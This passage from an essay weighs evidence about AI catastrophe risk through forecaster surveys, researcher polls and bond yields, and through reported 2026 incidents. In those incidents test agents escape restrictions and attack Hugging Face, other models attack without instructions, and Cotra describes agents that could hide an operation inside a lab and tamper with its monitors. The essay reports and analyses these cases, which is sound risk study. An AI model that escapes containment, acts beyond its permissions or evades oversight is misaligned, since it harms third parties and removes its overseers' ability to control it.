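The same team found this effect with hurricanes and floods. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. But the effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) showed that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon's *Close encounters* adds that people who learn how nearly the event caused harm are more likely to protect themselves.

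These are mostly hypothetical choices, and behaviour in real storms is less clear. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter, who found that this unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached weeks later.

Organisations can also fail to learn of their near misses. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A manager who took few reports as a sign of safety would have been most reassured when NASA emphasised safety least.

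A near miss can be somewhat reassuring because the defences held, but it also shows that they are being tested. Between 1905 and 1913 Europe's diplomats settled four crises that might have led to war between great powers. Laplace's rule gives a one in six chance that a fifth would end in war. At one crisis every two years, that comes to about 8 percent a year. Applied only to the count of quiet years, the same rule gave 2 percent.

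### When a good record is strong evidence

American airlines made well over 100 million flights between February 2009 and January 2025 without a major crash. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the risk of such a crash was below about 1 in 33 million flights. If it had been one in a million, we would expect about a hundred crashes. Here a good record is strong evidence because there were so many flights and the next one closely resembles those before it. One crash also does little to make another more likely, and nobody can hide the loss of an airliner.

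Engineers also have reasons for confidence that don't depend on counting crashes. Feynman wrote that manufacturers developing an aircraft engine usually test the materials first, then single parts such as bearings, then the whole engine, so they find most faults cheaply and learn how each part fails. NASA had designed the shuttle's main engine all at once, which made its faults hard to trace and expensive to fix. Feynman admired the shuttle's flight software, though. An independent group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and found unexpected errors only about six times. Some managers had recently proposed cutting back these tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

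Aviation also collects reports of near misses. Pilots and controllers can describe their mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which a technology-policy researcher has recommended as a model for AI developers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). Reports help only if somebody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, and 67 people died. The helicopter route there ran beneath the landing path to one of the runways, a hazard that very few of those 100 million flights had faced. The Federal Aviation Administration already had the data from which investigators counted 85 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

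## What do experts, investors and the public now expect of AI?

AI has no record comparable to the airlines' more than 100 million similar flights, so anyone judging how dangerous it may become mostly has to ask other people or infer an answer from share and bond prices.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting ordinary events. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, but the two groups stayed far apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put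 it at 3 percent.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
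| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the experts seem to have expected every technology to move fast. They predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

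People who forecast the first three years well were no more or less worried about human extinction than people who forecast them badly. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The errors do weaken the argument that the danger is remote because AI will develop slowly, since the forecast of slow development has already proved wrong.

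### What the institute's panel expects now

The institute now runs monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, about thirteen years before that date, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's AI.

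The panel's forecasts have been catching up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from the AI company Anthropic. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance about twice as much as experts have, although they started lower.

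The panel also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

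*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, which closed on June 10 and asked about harm. Experts gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as later, so the typical expert put the chance by 2035 at about 31 percent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

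The institute also asked how likely it is that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. It asked for one estimate if progress is slow and AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and another if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
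|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore be about how fast it will improve, and the tournament's participants misjudged that speed.

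The same experts expect large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median expert also thought rapid progress would raise annual economic growth in advanced economies from about 2 percent to 5 percent.

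Some of these answers are easy to misread. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after a critic writing as titotal found an error in how it had described one early result. The question behind that result had asked panellists to predict what other panellists would later say, rather than how likely something was. The AGI question is similar, since it asks whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

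### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, to get views from across the field rather than from a selected panel. About 15 percent responded, or 2,778 people. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

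Few people can have a settled opinion about such a number, and the answers depended on the wording. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause it, so these estimates should have been lower. Instead, 51 percent of this group put the chance at 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent of those who answered the broader question, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

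Forecasts of dates depended far more on how the question was asked. Some researchers gave the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability of this happening by fixed years, and their answers implied an even chance in 34 years.

We also don't know how the 85 percent who didn't respond would have answered. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance that seniority or country didn't skew the results, but worried people may still have been more likely to reply. People who choose to take part can have very different views from the field as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject, asked nearly the same question before it began,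 gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and reported the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from harms such as discrimination and threats to privacy. A different survey seems to support the critics. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Extinction was not the main worry for most of them, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent thought them about equal and 9 percent saw more risks.

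The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a researcher can think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. Grace and colleagues found something similar: 86 percent of their respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger. In the same survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

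Both surveys are also old for such a fast-changing field. O'Donovan's team did its fieldwork in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length before answering became common. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower rate and 39 percent chose a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so we can't measure the change, but opinion has probably moved towards caution.

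### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. But they asked only for the option to slow down, so a signatory might think the danger quite small.

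CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's estimate in September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

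Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), joined its board that month. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it without better alignment. Christiano names a mechanism and makes the outcome depend on whether alignment improves, but like Babson in 1929, he gives no date.

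Axios also points out that inside an AI laboratory, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Nobody calculated that figure from past cases, as NASA's engineers could with rockets. It is still a very high risk for someone to assign to the product he works on.

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a forecast that we can soon check. He put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over half, with 65 percent as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. That is a much lower bar than the panel's definition, so his date conflicts less with the panel's median of 2050 than it seems to. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do and doesn't address what harm will follow.

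Company leaders began asking for limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". The Trump administration answered that America can't pause because China won't. In late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, published that month, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

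A few days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean fifty people or a thousand, so the article is better evidence that the worry exists than of how common it is.

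Unlike the mortgage managers who were buying second homes in 2005, these insiders are warning of danger. People who criticise their employer's main product usually have something to lose, which makes them more believable. But a warning that AI may soon be too powerful to control also advertises how powerful the company's AI is. A company also gives up much less under a limit that binds every company than it would by stopping alone. I would give most weight to the employees who resigned or publicly gave a numerical estimate, and least to proposals that take effect only if rivals agree.

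Some prominent researchers outside the companies expect slower effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They argue its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They also think society has neglected its own resilience most. They disagree with Christiano mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, so more benchmark results are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

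### A boom without optimism

A majority of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. The pollsters AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October.

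The institute's surveys suggest that the public expects less from AI than experts do, both good and bad, and likes the prospect less. Members of the public gave a major harm from AI by 2050 about half the probability that experts did. They expected AI to take until 2037 to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably, while the median expert said 2030. Only 42 percent of the public thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. The polls above might make the public seem more frightened than the experts, but someone who tells a pollster that there is "a risk" may have in mind a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent.

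The economist Paul Krugman noticed the same gloom in the second half of 2025, when he compared the AI boom with the internet boom in *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?* Spending on computers and software had already matched its 1999 peak as a share of output, but Americans were much gloomier. About 60 percent were satisfied with how things were going in the country in 1999, compared with about half that share in 2025. In April 1999, 47.4 percent thought jobs were plentiful, compared with 26.9 percent in August 2025.

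The general confidence of 1929 or 2005 is missing. Krugman offers three reasons: the economy was weaker than the usual measures showed, people feared AI in a way they had never feared the internet, and politics had made people more negative about everything else. He admits that the last is hard to prove. Optimism about AI is concentrated among the companies building it and the investors funding it.

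### The railway comparison

The historian Liaquat Ahamed wrote in June 2026 that the big technology companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and other start-ups were expected to spend between $800 billion and $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure for the next few years, or 2 to 3 percent of American output. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026), he compares this with the American railways. Builders doubled the network between 1865 and 1872, and spending peaked at nearly 5 percent of output.

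Railway companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, so they had to pay interest whether or not trains were full. Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the country, promised to raise $100 million for a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. European investors had grown wary after the war of 1870 between France and Prussia, and many American lines ran through places with few passengers. Cooke began lending the railway his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. On September 18, 1873, the big New York banks refused to lend him more and his bank closed. The stock exchange shut for ten days, and within two years a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

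Until recently, the AI boom looked safer because companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet were paying for data centres out of their profits. Ahamed thinks this is changing. Each company fears losing the race more than overspending, so even the largest are borrowing, some through private lenders or special-purpose companies. This matters because booms with rapidly growing debt have been much more likely to end in financial crises than booms in share prices alone. Ahamed gives no date for a crash. He had just finished a book on 1873, which perhaps inclined him to see a likeness to the railway boom of that time, but the large technology companies still have profits that most railways never had.

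EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes several ways an AI boom can end. The technology may disappoint, at least for some years, as the railways and the internet did. It may work well, but competition may keep its makers from earning enough to repay their investors. Or a few firms may win and the others fail. By late 2025, American share prices, measured against past earnings, were close to the record they set during the internet boom.

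In two of these endings, AI itself works. If competition destroyed the profits of the companies that make AI, their shares would collapse while everyone else went on using it. The railways also survived their crash. It set construction back by about five years, and two more booms followed before the century ended.

### Why share prices are poor evidence about harm

A fall in AI investments and harm done by AI systems are therefore separate risks. A crash could cost investors trillions and cause a recession without any AI system doing anything dangerous. An AI system could help someone cripple a power grid in a year when AI shares reach a record. People who call AI "a bubble" and those who call it "a threat" could both be right, though they sometimes sound as if they disagree.

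Share prices are fairly good evidence of the profits investors expect but much worse evidence of harm, partly because most of the harm would fall on other people. If a chatbot helped a criminal steal from a bank, the AI company's shareholders would lose only what a court or regulator made the company pay.

The same abilities can raise both profits and danger. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 a share if AI remained a capable assistant and $300 if it came to surpass the best humans. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second, as the panel's median expert thought. If investors see a 20 percent chance of the more powerful AI, the share is worth $140 and the chance of catastrophe is 3.6 percent. If a new model then persuades them that the more powerful AI has a 50 percent chance, the share rises to $200 and the chance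 of catastrophe to 6 percent, so an observer who took the higher price as a sign of safety would be wrong.

Market prices are least informative about the worst outcomes. As with nuclear war in 1962, nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so we could learn almost nothing about that risk from calm prices.

### What interest rates might show

Bonds may be a better guide to what investors expect of AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if people expect either extremely rapid growth or extinction, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have none. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

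Economists often write the relationship like this:

r = ρ + h + γg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting.
- h is the yearly chance that everyone dies.
- g is the yearly growth in what people consume.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

If ρ is 1 percent, g is 2 percent, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. If people come to expect growth of 5 percent, the rate rises to 6 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 percent a year, which would add about 1 percentage point to the rate. A 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year for the next decade would also add about 1 point, because people who became that rich would hardly need the repayment.

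Long-term real interest rates are a better test of investors' expectations than share prices, which hopes of profit and fears of disaster push in opposite directions. Low long-term real rates suggest that investors don't expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse. But low rates don't rule out the more moderate fears that experts report. The panel's median estimate, if AI progresses rapidly, is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050, or about 0.2 percent a year. Even if every investor accepted that estimate and expected the catastrophe to kill everyone, long-term rates would rise by only about 0.2 points, which is too little to detect.

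In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the paper's economic model, this means investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to think extreme outcomes less likely.

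A better chatbot is unlikely to have convinced investors that AI mattered less. Prices react only to surprises, so perhaps some releases were less impressive than traders had expected. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which lowers interest rates. The equation leaves this out because it assumes that everyone shares equally in growth, and the polls on jobs suggest that many Americans don't expect to. There were also few major releases in those two years, and plenty of other news moved bonds in the weeks after each one.

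Rising rates would be just as hard to interpret. Ahamed reports that war in the Middle East has raised long-term interest rates around the world in 2026, because investors fear inflation and slower growth. An economist who saw only the higher rates might mistake them for a sign that bond investors had begun to expect large economic effects from AI.

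## Does the record of earlier booms bear on AI risk?

Judging from calm alone whether a disaster is coming gives wrong answers in cases where we know what happened. AI has not caused a systemic catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and some writers conclude that the fear of one is unfounded. Anyone who has just read about 1914, 1929 and 2008 may conclude instead that people always miss the disaster and that calm is therefore a bad sign.

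### Four years without a catastrophe

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than its designers could build a still cleverer one, starting a runaway process. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, looked for what this would require and found no sustained self-improvement, no AI with strategic aims of its own and no lethal misalignment. He concludes that sixty years without them call for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism", and that governments should deal with visible harms such as lost jobs and the concentration of computing power. He admits that progress could still accelerate.

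Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, an essay written after the release of GPT-5, relies on more recent experience. Some governments had limited the computation that companies could use to train a model, fearing that models above the limit might be too dangerous. Companies then passed those limits, sometimes with models that anyone could download, and no disaster followed. The essay argues that engineers make a technology safe as they build it, since nobody would drive a car that occasionally blew up, but accepts that nobody can prove the future will be safe.

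In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure includes only deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows.

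Lewis makes one exception, for global nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to humanity's existence. It has never happened either, but he takes it seriously because he knows what thousands of warheads would do. So he too judges a danger by how it would work as well as by whether it has happened.

Four years without an AI catastrophe is a very short record. The formula that put an upper bound of 6.7 percent a year on the risk of war after 43 years of peace gives an upper bound here of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent a year. Even if the risk had been that high, four years without a catastrophe would have happened about one time in twenty. The 53 percent is a limit, not an estimate, and hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high.

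| Yearly risk of a catastrophe | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 99 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 96 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 81 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 41 percent | 89 percent |

Four quiet years would be only 1.2 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent as with one of 5 percent. They are even weaker evidence of low risk today if the risk has been rising. If it was 0.5 percent in the first year and doubled every year, the chance of four quiet years would have been 93 percent, and the risk in the fifth year would be 8 percent.

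El Louadi's sixty years without an AI catastrophe should hardly change the views of believers or sceptics, because both would have predicted none for most of that period. Nobody who fears runaway self-improvement expected it from the computers of 1975. The record would be better evidence if AI had been able to cause a catastrophe throughout.

He also argues that each dollar spent on AI research is yielding less progress. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, the set of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But by then the best models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so their gains on that test had to shrink. His evidence also stops in November 2025. A year later OpenAI placed its model GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards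 after security incident* (2026). That is a step towards Good's runaway process, though still far from it.

Freethink is right that the record counts against anyone who predicted disaster as soon as models passed a particular size. But it is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

### What would be better evidence of safety

A good record is convincing when there are many similar trials and nobody could hide a failure, as with airliners. Developers can get closer to that by deliberately testing each model. Suppose outside experts try to make a model deceive them or escape its test environment. They find the problem in 80 percent of models that have one, and wrongly report a problem in 10 percent of sound models. If sound and faulty models were equally common, a model that passes would be 4.5 times as likely to be sound as faulty.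 It would take about thirty years without a disaster to shift the odds between a 5 percent and a 0.2 percent yearly risk by as much.

These numbers are invented, and a real test is weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it is being watched. But the example shows why a review that sometimes fails models is more reassuring than one that passes every model.

Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress in December 2026 to require evidence of this sort. Plummer wanted companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to regulators and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Incident reports matter because a record without known failures proves little if companies can keep failures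 to themselves. At the same hearing, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that without mandatory rules the government would see private companies' security failures as if through a "soda straw" (Lexie White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

### Is calm a bad sign?

Some people do foresee catastrophes, as Durnovo and Warburg did. Calm is also usually not followed by catastrophe. The economists whom An and colleagues studied forecast growth for nearly every year, whether or not a recession came, and share booms without rapid borrowing were no more dangerous than average years. Anyone who had treated calm as a warning would have sold shares and prepared for war in most decades of the last two centuries.

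The argument also has a logical flaw. If calm raises the chance of a disaster, the absence of calm must lower it. In the earlier example of 1,000 countries, optimism raised the chance of a financial crisis from 7 percent to 7.8 percent. Of the 193 countries without optimism, 7 have a crisis, or 3.6 percent. Someone who would have worried more about AI if everyone were calm should find the present alarm comforting. Hardly anyone reasons that way, and a person who worries more whether the public is calm or alarmed is not using the public mood as evidence.

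Public alarm is a poor guide for a similar reason. In a Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological doom before 1914, when most people expected steady progress, but one such fear after another since 1918. If people nearly always fear some technological doom, their fear of AI in 2026 is weak evidence that it is justified. He asks instead for an argument with no critical step missing.

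### The incidents of 2026 as near misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In September, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

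The shelved model is the more reassuring of the two, because a safety review stopped it before the public could use it. It also shows that a leading company can train a model and find out only afterwards that it falls short. The July attack harmed Hugging Face, so it was a near miss only by the standard of a systemic catastrophe.

It was not the only such event. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed attacks that their models carried out without instructions, although their developers had already given those models internet access, on purpose or by accident. EconoTimes reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, concerns at least 80 escapes from test environments. If that number is right, and none of the 80 led to a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk from each escape is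 3.7 percent. At that rate, another 80 escapes would almost certainly include at least one catastrophe. The true risk is probably much lower, but a count of harmless escapes can't establish that.

Observers disagree about what the July attack means. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours new technology, told Congress that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs. METR and others also say that companies had deliberately lowered some safeguards for testing. Chilson is right about the cause, but a technology is no safer because its accidents trace back to human decisions, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger did.

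Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack may be the last clear warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls it "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which is a measure of distance rather than probability. She fears that agents could hide a lasting operation inside an AI company, tamper with the systems meant to find it and bring in later, more capable models, while the company hands them more of its work. She expected agents to be able to start such an operation within about six months.

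Her prediction has a date and a mechanism, which most warnings before 2008 lacked. But it is about what agents will be able to do, and a hidden operation that succeeded would look from outside much like one that never began. She admits that she had underestimated the attack in five ways before she examined it, which makes her somewhat more credible, since investigators more often report that they knew all along.

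The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Lawyers wrote that four months after the attack, with every reason to think so, and hindsight bias alone could explain it. The complaint's claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack is more useful, because a court can check it against dated records.

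### Did anyone change course?

On August 18, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, at least for a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so the attack alone may not have been enough to cause it.

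OpenAI also changed its explanation of the attack. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the attack mainly as a security failure and later recognised that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. NASA, by contrast, narrowed its definition of engine failure before the Challenger accident. Even so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's technical report in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complaining that the company still considered the problem mostly prosaic.

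On September 20, about ten weeks after the July attack, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model gaining limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. The new precautions had not prevented another escape, but they had improved detection. In July, by California's account, OpenAI did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

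OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out further changes. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts staff and pauses the work, and the company says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. These measures are sensible, but the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's plans for preventing a repeat. An internal group handles disputes between employees about whether to disclose an incident.

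Governments have mostly made proposals. Within two weeks of the attack, House members had introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By September, three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation largely prompted it.

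On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. At a hearing on the attack the next day, senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In November three House members published an outline of another bill, which would require companies to enforce their own safety frameworks and impose civil penalties for violations.

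On December 2, lawmakers were still debating whether existing law was enough. Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing law fell short before Congress wrote more laws. One gap Johnson identifies is that the main federal law against hacking applies only to someone who intends to gain unauthorised access, and in many of these cases no person had asked the AI to break in.

Five months is not long by historical standards. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years after the panic of 1907, and governments agreed on limits for CFCs two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. AI may change too fast for regulation at that pace. Burlison used this point to argue against hasty regulation, since a rule that takes two or three years to write may apply to technology that no longer exists. The argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty to report incidents,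 which would still make sense for a model that nobody has built yet.

### AI beside 1914, 1929 and 2008

| | 1914 | 1929 | 2008 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the vital information? | A few officials in Berlin and Vienna | Many lenders and brokers | Banks and investors, each with a part | Mostly a few companies |
| Did insiders warn? | Some generals, mainly in private | A few bankers | A few, mostly inside their firms | Many, in public |
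| Did the danger grow with the boom? | Partly, as richer states bought bigger armies | Yes, through borrowing | Yes, through borrowing | Probably, through more capable models |
| How fast did trouble spread? | Five weeks from assassination to general war | Days for shares, three years for the economy | Thirteen months from the first market freeze to Lehman's failure | About two and a half days for the July attack |
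| Could people recover? | Yes, after enormous loss of life | Yes, in about seven years for American output | Yes, in about four years for American output | From most accidents, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control |
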